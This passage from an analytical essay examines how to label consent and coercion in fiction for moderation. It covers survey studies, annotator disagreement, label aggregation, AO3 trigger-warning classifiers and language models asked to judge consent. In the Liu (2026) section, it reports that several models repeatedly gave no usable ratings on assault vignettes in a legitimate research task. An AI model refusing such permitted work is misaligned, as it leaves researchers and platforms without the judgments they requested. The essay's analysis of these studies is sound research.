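
The results suggest that writing a definition is unlikely to settle disputes. Under "no means no", Lucy's undisputed words were enough to establish that she hadn't consented, yet 35 per cent of the people given that definition still wouldn't convict. The traditional definition requires force, and the Pennsylvania court held that the evidence in the real case didn't show it, but 53 per cent of the people given this definition favoured conviction.

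Some participants may have been using different ideas of consent. Across all five groups, 72 per cent agreed that Lucy had made it clear to Dave that she didn't consent, and 40 per cent agreed that she really did consent. Those figures add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent agreed with both statements. They weren't necessarily confused, because someone who takes consent to be a state of mind can believe that Lucy expressed a refusal but was privately willing.

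There are two reasons not to make too much of this study. Participants read their definition once, without training or correction, whereas a platform can train annotators and check their work. Outlook also explains less than the size of the gap suggests. Kahan's statistical model, which included outlook, sex, age, education, region, religion and politics, accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in verdicts by one standard measure, so two people with the same background could easily disagree about Dave.

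Encouragingly, the stricter "no means no" definition changed how some people saw the evidence as well as how they voted. People who received it were about 10 points less likely to believe that Lucy had consented, and fewer of them thought that convicting Dave would be unfair. Kahan had expected people who wanted to acquit to resist the definition by changing their view of the facts.

### Why a lie seems to leave consent intact

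Kahan's participants disagreed with one another, but people can also agree among themselves and disagree with the guide. Most philosophers who write about consent think it is invalid when obtained by lying about a condition the other person has set. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found that most other people disagree. In one vignette, Ellen tells Frank that she refuses to sleep with married men. He is married but says he isn't, and she sleeps with him. Participants rated how far she had consented on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 77. They still thought Frank had acted wrongly, giving his behaviour an average of 85 for wrongness.

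The pattern held in more than two dozen scenarios, most with averages above 60. It appeared when a surgeon lied about whether a patient's insurance would pay, when police lied about what they were searching for, and when a seller lied about termites.

Sommers gave 111 people one of two stories about Kevin, who wants to sleep with Ann. In one he lies about being married, and in the other he threatens to spread an embarrassing secret of hers unless she agrees. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Another group had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong, so a difference in moral disapproval doesn't explain the gap.

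Westen suspected that the Texas grand jurors asked only whether the woman at knifepoint had chosen to submit. If Sommers's participants had understood "consent" in that sense, they would have given both of Kevin's stories a high rating, since Ann agrees in both. They seem instead to have asked a moral question and answered it differently from the philosophers.

Participants did think some lies undermined consent. When a man climbed into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and let her think he was his brother, the average rating was only 26. Sommers proposes that people ask whether the lie concerns the essence of the act, not how much it matters to the person deceived. In a test of this idea, a character named Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students. He cares a lot about whether the students will learn anything and little about which part of his body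 the professor examines. Participants still thought a lie about the body part undermined his consent more than a lie about whether the students would learn.

The explanation would be circular if "essential" just meant whatever people think invalidates consent, so Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looks for a measure of essence that doesn't mention consent. Of two tests based on how people describe actions, one predicted their judgments of consent and the other didn't. The explanation therefore has some independent support, but only from one of the tests.

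English law similarly treats impersonation, and lies closely connected to the physical act, more seriously than other lies. A platform could adopt this distinction and expect most annotators to find it natural. If its guide instead said that any lie about a stated condition invalidates consent, annotators who relied on their own sense of "consent" would label scenes like Ellen and Frank's "consensual". They would probably agree with one another, so a high agreement score would hide the mistake, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn it.

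Sommers's averages also hide much disagreement. In one vignette, Rafael lies to Allison about having HIV and infects her. The average consent rating was 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 42. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is about 50, when half of the participants answer 0 and the other half 100. Many participants must therefore have held firm, opposing opinions rather than being unsure.

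### Who counts as forced

Annotators may also disagree about coercion because they judge the pressured character's action differently. In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom* (Phillips and Knobe, 2009), 52 people in a North Carolina shopping mall read about a captain whose ship will sink in a storm unless he lightens it. In one version he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other, facing the same storm, he throws his wife overboard. Participants rated whether the storm had forced him to do it, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife.

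The effect also appeared when the pressure came from a person. In the scenario, a chief of surgery orders a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the hospital's rules require the doctor to obey. When the doctor disliked the patient and the drug cured her, the average rating for "forced" was 4.9. When the doctor liked the patient and knew the drug would kill her, it was 2.9. Another group rated whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the averages were 5.5 and 2.9, respectively.

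Phillips and Knobe conclude that people first make a quick moral judgment, which then affects what options seem open. For example, disobeying the chief of surgery seems like a real option when obeying means killing someone. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* extends this kind of explanation to judgments about causes and intentions.

This may be a reasonable way to use the word "forced" rather than a bias. On Wertheimer's account of coercion, whether someone has a reasonable alternative depends partly on what giving in would involve. The captain could in some sense have refused to drown his wife and gone down with the ship, and many people would think he should have.

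Two annotators who agree about a threat may still disagree about whether it forced anyone. Suppose the tenant in THE RENT, whose landlord will evict her unless she sleeps with him, is married. An annotator who thinks adultery is gravely wrong might believe she should have accepted eviction, and so see her as less forced than a more tolerant annotator would. Phillips and Knobe didn't test anything like this, and their samples were small. But a cautious guide writer would ask annotators what the landlord threatened to do, and leave out the word "forced".

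### Five sentences of fan fiction

All of these experiments used short vignettes or summaries of evidence, but *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* used fiction. The researchers searched a large collection of fan fiction for likely keywords and extracted 4,135 passages of five sentences each. Three annotators judged whether each passage needed a particular warning. The eight warnings covered violence, death, war, abduction, racism, homophobia, misogyny and ableism, but not sexual assault. The annotators were also judging what might distress a reader, not what the characters had agreed to. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about labels for consent.

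Agreement among annotators was fairly low. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism, with a mean of 0.35. For abduction, the warning closest to coercion, it was 0.25. At least one annotator wanted a warning on 1,901 passages, but all three wanted one on only 353.

Some annotators were more sensitive than others. Of the three who judged violence, one wanted a warning on 9 per cent of passages, while the other two each wanted one on 25 per cent. The instructions had asked all the annotators to imagine being a reader who had suffered the kind of harm they were judging, and they evidently imagined different readers. Carelessness probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement, since the researchers set no deadlines and met the annotators every week to discuss unclear passages.

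The agreement score for racism may be inflated. One of the original annotators disagreed with the other two more often than chance would predict (a kappa below zero), so the researchers had someone else redo that person's labels. That may have been the right decision if the annotator had misunderstood the task. If the annotator instead had a consistent but unusual view of racism, replacing the labels raised the score by removing a real disagreement. The negative kappa doesn't show which of these happened.

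The researchers tested eleven classifiers on sets in which half of the passages needed a warning, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Average accuracy was typically between 0.6 and 0.7, and the best classifier for a given warning usually reached 0.7 to 0.8. Accuracy for the classifiers trained on labelled examples dropped by about 0.1 to 0.2 when the test passages came from a different set of keywords. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores matter less than where the errors occurred.

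Most of the classifiers' difficulty was with passages on which the annotators disagreed. A classifier trained separately for each warning was right about 66 per cent of the passages on which all three annotators wanted a warning, but only 44 per cent of those on which two did. Mixtral, a language model given written instructions, was right about only 30 per cent of the passages on which one annotator wanted a warning. When annotators split, though, a classifier's answer can be counted as an error even if it matches the outvoted annotator's.

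How much annotators agree about consent depends on what they have to decide. Döring and Miller (2022), in *Consent Communication*, report a kappa of 0.72 from a study by Willis and colleagues of 50 bestselling pornographic films. The coders noted whether characters expressed explicit verbal consent, meaning that they said outright that they agreed to sex. The coders did not have to decide whether anyone had spoken freely, which would probably have produced more disagreement.

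Two studies of related labels suggest that people agree less when a label requires more interpretation. In *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis* (2023), annotators who only had to decide whether a sentence was sexual reached a kappa of 0.79, even without seeing the surrounding sentences. *The Perfect Victim* (2023) had five annotators label the attitudes that judges express towards victims of sexual violence. On a test of 25 sentences, they reached an alpha of 0.7 for broad categories, excluding sentences marked as irrelevant. Individual annotators matched the majority 72 per cent of the time on the broad categories and 54 per cent on the detailed ones. Scores from the two studies are only roughly comparable because the tasks are so different.

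### Four causes of disagreement

The fan-fiction researchers cite a list of causes, drawn up for offensive language by Sandri and colleagues (2023), that includes sloppy annotation, missing information, ambiguity and subjectivity. "Subjectivity" is too broad for consent, because it covers both people who define the word differently and people who have different values, and a guide can do much more about definitions than about values. In the hotel scene, where Ruth kisses the man who will decide next week whether to renew her contract, two annotators might disagree for any of these reasons:

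| Cause | Example | Would a better guide remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | One assumes that Ruth has other job offers, and the other assumes that she doesn't | No, but more of the book might |
| Carelessness | One skims past the sentence about the contract | Only partly |
| Different definitions | One thinks that coercion requires a spoken threat, and the other doesn't | Mostly |
| Different values | Both think that she was worried about her contract, but they disagree about whether Owen may accept a kiss from her | It can fix the label, but the disagreement remains |

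*Missing context* is the easiest cause to test for. If annotators agree after reading the rest of the novel, they disagreed because they lacked information. If the novel never supplies the missing fact, the annotation guide can at least include a rule to choose "unclear" instead of guessing.

*Carelessness* shows up when the same person labels the same scene again a month later. A careless annotator will often give a different answer, while someone who disagrees on principle will usually repeat the first one. A few easy scenes, such as one where a character is forced at gunpoint, also help catch people who aren't paying attention. A shorter guide may prevent some mistakes, but checking annotators' work and paying them decently probably prevent more.

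*Different definitions* are what guides are for, but Kahan's results suggest that a clearer definition won't bring all annotators together, at least without training.

*Different values* are harder to identify, because an annotator with unusual values can look like a careless one. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of persuasion in online arguments, tried to tell the two kinds of annotator apart. Annotators who judged whether comments told a story had a kappa of only 0.40. The researchers then sorted them into two groups by who tended to agree with whom, and kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. They took this as a sign of two perspectives. But grouping people by how much they agree tends to raise agreement within the groups even when the differences are random. A stricter test would form the groups on one set of texts and measure their agreement on another.

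Even if a guide gets annotators with different values to give a scene the same label, readers of the novel will still disagree about it, because they never see the guide.

### What to do with a three-to-two split

Suppose five careful annotators have read everything there is to read about Ruth and Owen. Three label the scene "coerced", two label it "consensual", and discussion changes nobody's mind. There are at least five ways for a platform to turn this into an output:

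| Method | Output for the scene |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Coerced" |
| One prescribed rule | "Coerced" if the rule covers unspoken power over a job; "not coerced" if it requires force |
| Predicting each annotator | Coerced, coerced, coerced, consensual, consensual |
| Choosing a jury | Either label, depending on who is on the jury |
| Reporting the spread | 60 per cent "coerced", 40 per cent "consensual" |

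**Majority voting** is simple, but it produces the same label as it would if all five had agreed. It is also unstable. If readers in general were split 60 to 40, the chance that at most two of five randomly chosen readers would say "coerced" is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.32

So nearly a third of such panels would give the scene the opposite label. But the platform doesn't have to require a majority. The fan-fiction researchers point out that a one-vote threshold suits a system that warns readers, because it misses little, while a higher threshold suits moderation, because it raises fewer false alarms.

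Röttger and colleagues, who drew the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive labelling, recommend prescribing one rule when a platform wants its labels to reflect a single view. The drawback is that whoever writes the rule settles the moral question for everyone. If the rule requires force for coercion, the three annotators who thought Ruth was coerced have to label the scene "not coerced", and their objection won't appear in the data.

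Davani and colleagues (2022) preserve the objection by predicting each annotator's label separately. Their model has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. In classifying hate speech and emotions, it performed at least as well as a model trained on majority labels, and it also shows when the predicted annotators disagree. But a platform that needs one label still has to combine the five predictions, and a majority vote would discard the objection again. The model also learns each annotator's habits, including bad ones, so if one annotator always skims long paragraphs, it may reproduce the resulting errors.

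Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed **jury learning**, in which a model also predicts individual annotators' labels, but the developer then decides what kinds of people make up the jury and in what proportions. For example, the three annotators who said "coerced" might all have worked on short contracts, while the other two never had. If the model expects other people to divide in the same way, a jury of four short-contract workers and two others would call the scene coerced by four votes to two. A jury of two short-contract workers and four others would call it consensual by the same margin.

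One objection is that the developer can pick a jury that will give the answer they want. Gordon and colleagues persuasively reply that every labelled collection already has a jury, made up of whoever took the job, and that it is better to choose one openly. Knowing which juror characteristics matter is a more serious problem. In Kahan's study, balancing a jury by sex would have done nothing to balance the verdicts, and few platforms would want to ask annotators for their views on hierarchy and welfare cheats.

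Reporting the spread is the most honest of the five options, but "60 per cent coerced" means only that three of the five annotators chose that label. It doesn't mean that there is a 60 per cent chance that Owen coerced Ruth, or that he coerced her a moderate amount. It is also a very rough estimate of what readers in general would say. If the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 88 per cent. The same figure could also come from five people who had read too little of the book, so it would help to report the annotators' reasons along with their votes.

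For a warning, the platform could reasonably count even one or two votes as enough, or show readers how the votes split, since an unnecessary warning does the author little harm. Removal is more serious, and a prescribed rule seems best for it despite its faults, because an author can read the rule before posting but cannot know which five people will vote on the chapter.

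## Classifiers trained on fiction

Fan-fiction writers label their own stories for free, while hiring five annotators to read every chapter would be expensive. In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) downloaded nearly every public story on AO3, about 8 million works with 58 billion words, and turned the writers' tags into training labels. They called the collection the Webis Trigger Warning Corpus.

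The classifiers in this section date from 2022 and 2023 and are far smaller than current language models, so their low scores don't show that a current model would fail. Faults in the labels, however, would also affect the scores of a better model tested on the same labels.

### From an author's tag to a training label

Authors on AO3 can choose from its official warnings and also write tags in their own words. The 8 million works have 53 million of these free-form tags, 9.7 million of them distinct. A classifier needs a short, fixed list of labels, so the researchers merged the content-warning guidelines of eight universities into 36 warnings. Of these, 29 are specific, such as "incest" and "suicide", and seven are catch-alls, such as "other abuse".

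They then matched tags to warnings. Two people labelled the 2,000 most common tags by hand, which covered just over half of all the tags on the site. For many of the rest, the researchers relied on the *tag graph*, a set of links made by AO3's volunteer "tag wranglers", who connect tags with the same meaning to one standard tag and place narrower tags under broader ones. For example, the graph connects "#abuse (like a LOT of abuse)" to the standard tag "Abuse", so a story with that tag gets the warning "abuse". The researchers labelled the tag at the top of each group, applied its label to the tags below, and removed the link wherever a tag didn't fit.

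These inherited labels matched labels assigned by hand about 95 per cent of the time. This shows that the tags were translated well, but not that they describe the stories well, because the method never involves reading a story.

Wiegmann and colleagues used 1,092,322 English works in their experiments. They left out very long, very short and unpopular works, works with too many unmatched tags, and all works without a warning. They acknowledge that a classifier trained only on works with warnings might not work properly on works without one.

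The rule that matters most here separates two kinds of sexual tag. A tag counts as "pornography" if it indicates a sex act without intent to harm, and as "sexual abuse" if it indicates that somebody is forced into sexual action. This sounds like the distinction between consensual and coerced sex, but the detailed rules divide things up differently:

| Tag on the story | Warning it produces |
|---|---|
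| A sex act, with no sign of intent to harm | Pornography |
| A "non-consensual" sex act | Sexual abuse |
| "Sexual harassment" or "Voyeurism" | Sexual abuse |
| "Mind-control" | Abuse |
| "Extortion" | Other abuse |

If the author of THE SPELL tagged it "mind-control", the story would count as abuse but not as sexual abuse, even if the enchanted knight and the woman slept together. THE RENT, tagged "extortion", would count as "other abuse". The published rules don't mention dubious consent. Intent to harm also differs from lack of consent, since a man who wrongly believes a woman is willing may intend her no harm.

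### Is coercion harder to detect than sex?

Wiegmann and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier. XGBoost, which counts the words in a story and combines many small decision trees, performed best on both sexual labels. Its F1 was 0.88 for pornography and 0.39 for sexual abuse.

These programs may well be able to detect sex easily but not coercion, though the two scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

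Part of the gap between XGBoost's F1 of 0.88 for pornography and 0.39 for sexual abuse comes from how common the labels are. Pornography is on 56 per cent of the stories and sexual abuse on 11 per cent. A program that put "pornography" on every story would have an F1 of 0.72, and one that put "sexual abuse" on every story would have 0.21. XGBoost improved on these by 0.16 and 0.18. It still did better on pornography, where it covered more than half of the distance to a perfect score, compared with less than a quarter for sexual abuse.

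Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because some much rarer labels scored higher:

| Warning | Share of stories | XGBoost's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 56% | 0.88 |
| Violence | 14% | 0.33 |
| Death | 14% | 0.26 |
| Sexual abuse | 11% | 0.39 |
| Childbirth | 4% | 0.63 |
| Incest | 3% | 0.53 |

Sexual abuse scored higher than violence and death, which are both more common, so pornography is the outlier. Authors tag sex in great detail, and the typical story with the pornography label has three tags that support it, compared with one for most other labels. The label therefore rarely depends on an author remembering one particular tag.

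The scores for childbirth and incest suggest that vocabulary matters too. A story about childbirth will probably contain "pregnant", and one about incest will probably contain "brother" or "sister", so a program can detect these themes just by counting words. Coercion has no such reliable vocabulary. The tenant in THE RENT, for example, might say only "all right". This is evidence for the tempting conclusion.

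**Missing tags** could also lower the score. An author may leave out a tag to avoid giving away the plot, or choose the official "Rape/Non-Con" warning and see no need for a tag as well. Since the labels come from free-form tags, a story with only the warning would presumably be labeled as free of sexual abuse, and detecting the rape would count as an error.

How many tags would have to be missing to explain a score of 0.39? Suppose a perfect classifier finds every story that contains sexual abuse, including every tagged one, so that its recall is 1. Its F1 falls to 0.39 only if its precision is about 0.24:

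2 × 0.24 × 1 / (0.24 + 1) ≈ 0.39

Missing tags probably explain only part of the low score. For them to explain all of it, authors would have to leave the tag off about three quarters of the stories that contain sexual abuse, which is hard to believe on a site whose users take tagging so seriously.

Results from a competition support the same conclusion. *Overview of PAN 2023* (Bevendorff, Borrego-Obrador and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to predict 32 warnings on 341,246 AO3 works of up to 6,000 words. Only two of the six teams beat the organisers' XGBoost program on the main measure, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for all the warnings. Sahin, Kucukkaya and Toraman (2023) won with a score of 0.352. Their program, described in *ARC-NLP at PAN 2023*, splits a story into overlapping 200-word segments, uses a small language model to turn each segment into a list of numbers, and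 feeds these lists in order to a second network that predicts the warnings.

Sahin and colleagues report a score of 0.748 for sexual assault, but this averages the F1 for stories with the label and the F1 for stories without it. The second is easy to get right because 90 per cent of the stories don't have the label. Their other figures imply an F1 of about 0.54 for finding sexual assault, compared with about 0.96 for pornographic content. (Both are slightly flattering, since the team used the same stories to choose the best version of each model.)

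The same figures imply that the program caught only about 48 per cent of the stories tagged for sexual assault, and that about 63 per cent of its flags matched a tag. If missing tags were the main problem, one would expect the program to catch most of the tagged stories and a great many of its flags to be counted as wrong. This isn't conclusive, because training on incomplete tags can also make a program flag too few stories.

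A broad category is harder to learn. "Sexual abuse" in the Webis corpus covers rape, sexual harassment, voyeurism and stalking, and a story about a man who watches his neighbour through a window may share few words with a story about a rape. The published scores don't separate these, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers did well on rape and badly on the rest. But breadth alone isn't enough to cause a low score, because the classifiers did very well on "pornography", which also covers a wide range of practices.

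Some of the classifiers worked from **truncated texts**. RoBERTa, an older language model, accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a similar model called Longformer accepts 4,096. The median story has about 3,000 words, so RoBERTa usually gets only the opening. *Siamese Networks In Trigger Detection Task* (Su, Han and Qi, 2023) reports a competition score of 0.27 across all the warnings for a program that used the first 505 words of each story, and 0.35 for one that also used the last 505. The second program also had a different design, but it would be surprising if the endings hadn't helped.

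XGBoost worked from the full text, so truncation doesn't explain the 0.39. Its weakness is that, like naive Bayes, it ignores word order. So none of the four classifiers used both the full text of a long story and its word order.

The program by Sahin and colleagues more or less did both. But they first deleted English "stop words", very common words that programmers often treat as uninformative. Many standard lists of these include "no" and "not". If theirs did, they were using the program to detect sexual assault in stories with those words removed.

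A more basic problem with comparing 0.88 and 0.39 is that neither score measures how well a classifier tells coerced sex from consensual sex. About 60 per cent of the stories labelled "sexual abuse" are also labelled "pornography", so the two labels aren't alternatives. A fairer test would take only the stories labelled "pornography" and see whether a classifier could pick out the roughly 12 per cent also labelled "sexual abuse". Wiegmann and colleagues don't report that test.

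Even that test would concern whole stories, so a novel with three happy love scenes and one rape would get both labels, and neither would show which scenes it applied to. Two later studies that used language models don't answer the question either. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* used short passages but had no warning for sexual assault, and the labelling prompt in the 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues covers fiction, fan fiction and explicit content, but not consent.

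### Connecting characters to clues elsewhere in the story

"He kissed her" is a harmless sentence until the reader remembers that "he" is the landlord who threatened to evict her two pages earlier. *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis*, a 2023 paper from a Polish research institute, describes a system that makes this kind of connection. It uses *coreference resolution*, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. The system has four steps:

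1. A language model, trained on sentences that three people had labelled, marks each sentence in the story as sexual or not.
2. A second program groups the words that refer to each character, so that "he" in one sentence goes with "my guardian" in another.
3. The system checks each group for cues from a fixed list.
4. If a group contains a cue and also includes a word in a sexual sentence, the system labels the story "harmful".

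The researchers made the list by comparing word use between stories that professional moderators had flagged and other erotic stories. Most of the cues are words for relatives, teachers and young people, and the system also detects ages up to 17. "Husband" and "wife" count against the harmful label because they rarely appeared in the flagged stories.

The reported accuracy on 164 new stories was 84 per cent. That is not much better than the 79 per cent a program would have scored by labelling every story "not harmful", since only 34 were harmful. The reported accuracy is also not quite consistent with the reported recall of 80 per cent and precision of 70.5 per cent, which would mean about 18 mistakes and an accuracy of 89 per cent.

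An ordinary RoBERTa model without the coreference step had a higher reported accuracy (88 per cent) but a lower F1 (0.68 against 0.75). The new system's recall advantage is about three stories out of 34, so it is too early to say which approach is better.

Another comparison in the paper is more persuasive. When the researchers looked for the same cues only inside the sexual sentences, recall fell from 80 per cent to 14 per cent. Most of the cues were evidently elsewhere in the story, just as the explanation of the wife's "no" in THE GAME is in an earlier chapter.

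But the system's "harmful" label depends mainly on the characters' ages and family ties, not on whether anyone consents. The researchers started with stories that moderators had classed as child sexual abuse material, then widened the category to include incest and sexual relationships between young people and much older people or people with authority over them. In the paper's example, a pupil whispers to her teacher that she doesn't want to, but her refusal plays no part in the rules.

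Ignoring the refusal makes no difference in that story, because a child can't consent to sex with an adult. But it would matter a lot in stories about adults. The system could label a story about two willing adult cousins "harmful" and pass one in which a husband rapes his wife. The words "husband" and "wife" would make the system more likely to pass the second story.

Someone could adapt the method by replacing the cues with words such as "landlord", "boss" and "prison guard". In the hotel scene, it might then connect the man Ruth kisses with the man who will decide on her contract, which a program that reads one sentence at a time can't do. The adapted method would also flag every romance between a manager and an employee, because it would detect that one character has power over another but not whether he abuses it.

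### When few of the stories depict coercion

Violence looks easier to detect than sexual abuse in some experiments. Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warnings*, trained classifiers to predict AO3's official warning for graphic violence, and the best type scored between 0.86 and 0.89. It worked by weighing individual words. "Blood" was the strongest sign of violence, and "kiss" was the strongest sign that a story was not violent. (A coercion classifier with the same habit would take Ruth's kiss as reassuring.)

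These scores are much higher than the 0.33 for violence in the Webis experiments, even though the stories come from the same site. One reason is that half of the stories in each sample were violent, compared with about 13 per cent of stories on the whole site. If the classifier that scored 0.86 caught violent stories and wrongly flagged others at the same rates on the whole site, its F1 would be about 0.62. That is still well above 0.33, and the remaining difference may come from the different labels or from the choice of non-violent stories.

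An earlier version of the study, also titled *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022), shows the effect of rarity. It used the same 5,753 violent stories in two experiments, adding 8,629 non-violent stories in one and 23,012 in the other. With more non-violent stories, the best F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.68, but accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier would have seemed to improve.

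The same thing would happen with coercion. Imagine a site with 10,000 stories, of which 500 depict coercion. A classifier has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the stories without coercion. It catches 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500. Its precision is therefore

450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 0.49

So more than half of its flags are wrong, although it is right about 95 per cent of the stories without coercion. Its accuracy is 94.75 per cent, slightly worse than that of a program that never flags anything. The next table shows how precision changes with the number of coercive stories when the classifier stays the same:

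| Stories with coercion, out of 10,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

A developer who tested this classifier on a balanced sample could truthfully advertise 95 per cent precision, but most of its flags might be wrong on a platform that bought it. To reach 90 per cent precision on the site with 500 coercive stories, the classifier could wrongly flag only 50 of the other 9,500, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent.

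The invented classifier also has far higher recall than the competition winner. The figures from Sahin and colleagues imply a recall of about 48 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent for sexual assault. At those rates, a classifier would catch about 240 of the 500 stories and wrongly flag roughly 300 others.

Whether a precision of 49 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged stories. The invented classifier would help volunteers who look for missing warnings, because they could read 925 stories instead of 10,000 and still find nine tenths of those containing coercion. A platform that automatically removed every flagged story would take down 475 by mistake. Before choosing either use, a platform would need to label a random sample of its own stories, because precision measured on another collection depends on how common coercion was there.

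## Language models asked to judge consent

Unlike the classifiers trained on authors' tags, a current language model can process a whole novel along with a written definition and give reasons for its label. These abilities don't show that it judges consent well, and the studies that come closest to testing this mostly asked models about other subjects, such as a dishonest shop assistant, a victim's character or a letter of apology.

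### Model sessions in place of people

Courts often have to guess what ordinary people would think, and surveys are expensive. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments with language models as the participants to test whether models could help. One came from Sommers's work on lies and consent.

A model that is simply asked for its opinion may recite a legal rule from its training data. If it receives two versions of a story side by side, it may also detect which difference the researcher hopes to find. Arbel avoided the second problem by using the developers' programming interfaces, where each session starts with no memory of any other, and giving each session one randomly chosen version of the story. The model therefore couldn't adjust its answer about one version to fit its answer about the other. Arbel then compared the average ratings for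 the two versions, as one would with people.

Arbel also ran the experiment with and without personas. In the persona sessions, the model was told to answer as an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat. There were 202 personas and eight models, which gives 1,616 sessions with personas and the same number without.

In the story, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the item itself to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but lies about the points. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far he had consented. These are the averages, with personas for the models:

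| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much it mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much it mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Consent: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more after it. The models' average ratings show the same pattern. Seven of the eight gave higher consent ratings after that lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave slightly lower ones, but the difference was small and could be due to chance.

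If each model had been equally likely to go either way, seven or more of the eight would have matched people only about 3.5 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is, because they learned from much of the same text. Sommers published the original experiment in 2020, so the models may also have encountered its findings in training, and running them in separate sessions wouldn't remove that influence. Arbel concedes that the design can't rule this out. The result is still encouraging, since legal textbooks generally treat lies that matter more as more damaging to consent, and a model reproducing that view would have given the opposite pattern.

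### Matching the public and being right

People's consent ratings rose by 1.04 points between the two versions, while the models' rose by only about 0.35. The models' ratings were also much lower overall.

This matters when someone turns ratings into labels. Suppose a platform counts any average above 4, the midpoint of the scale, as consent. Using people's ratings, it would label the purchase consensual after the lie about the points and non-consensual after the lie about the item. Using the models' ratings, it would label the purchase non-consensual both times, so the labels would not show the pattern that the models share with people.

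A platform can't fix this by multiplying the models' effects by three. In Arbel's experiment on negligence, people and models rated how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution. Learning that most people take it raised the models' ratings about twice as much as the human participants' ratings. So the models exaggerated one human tendency and understated another. Arbel concludes that they are better at showing "what tends to matter" than how much it matters.

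A label could match public opinion perfectly and still be wrong. Most philosophers who write about consent would give a low rating after either lie if the customer had made the points a condition of buying. By that standard, the models' ratings are better than people's where the two differ most. But the models may not have reasoned better. Arbel speculates that safety training lowers all their consent ratings, whether or not the case deserves a low one.

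Arbel distinguishes legal standards that depend on what people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead an ordinary consumer, from those that set out what people ought to do. Arbel treats consent as a mixture of the two. For descriptive labels, a model that reproduces readers' judgments is useful. For prescriptive labels, if the rule is that lies invalidate consent, a model that treats consent obtained by lying as valid misapplies the rule, however many people would agree with the model.

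Models also differ in whose judgments they match most closely. In Arbel's remaining experiment, a customer pays a hidden fee after a flyer and a salesperson have promised that there is none. The original researchers had asked ordinary people and legal professionals from Harvard and Yale the same questions, and the ordinary people rated the customer's consent higher than the professionals did. Overall, five of the eight models gave ratings closer to those of ordinary people, and three, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave ratings closer to those of the professionals. On consent alone, the models' average was about midway between the two groups. A platform that changes its model might therefore change whose opinions its labels reflect, even if its policy stays the same.

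And opinion changes. A model that matched the readers of 1890 perfectly on Captain Hale's kiss would have shared their mistakes.

### When a victim had agreed at first

People sometimes think less of a victim who had agreed to some intimacy before an assault. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. It used a story in which Alicia meets Michael at a party, with three possible endings: nothing happens, Michael assaults her, or Michael forces her to continue after she agrees to sex and then wants to stop. The models rated Alicia's trustworthiness and moral character on scales from 1 to 9.

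In the human study that Liu used for comparison, people rated the victim 0.9 points lower if she had agreed at first. Liu reports that no model penalised her for this, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the five models, both versions of ChatGPT 5, produced ratings both for a victim who had agreed at first and for one who had not, and each model's average was 9.0 in both cases. Since 9 is the highest possible rating, the scale may have been too short to show a difference. One of the two models also gave the woman 9.0 when nothing had happened to her.

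Liu's question was also about Alicia's character. A model could rate her character the same in both versions and still label the assault "consensual" because she had agreed an hour earlier. A test of whether the model accounts for withdrawn consent would have to ask about consent.

The missing ratings are more informative than the ratings. Liu tried each version up to 30 times to get ten usable answers. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Alicia when she had initially agreed, but never produced a usable rating when she hadn't agreed at all. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no usable ratings for either assault. This pattern is bad for a classifier because the answers are missing where the coercion is clearest, though these are 2025 models and later ones may behave differently.

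### A partner with a sympathetic excuse

In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested newer models on coercive control and found that some changed their replies when a controlling man gave a different excuse. They wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She has given in, and asks for help with a letter that apologises for resisting and takes all the blame. They varied his reason and how upset he was, translated the message into nine languages, and sent every version seven times to each of seven models in June 2026, producing 3,528 replies.

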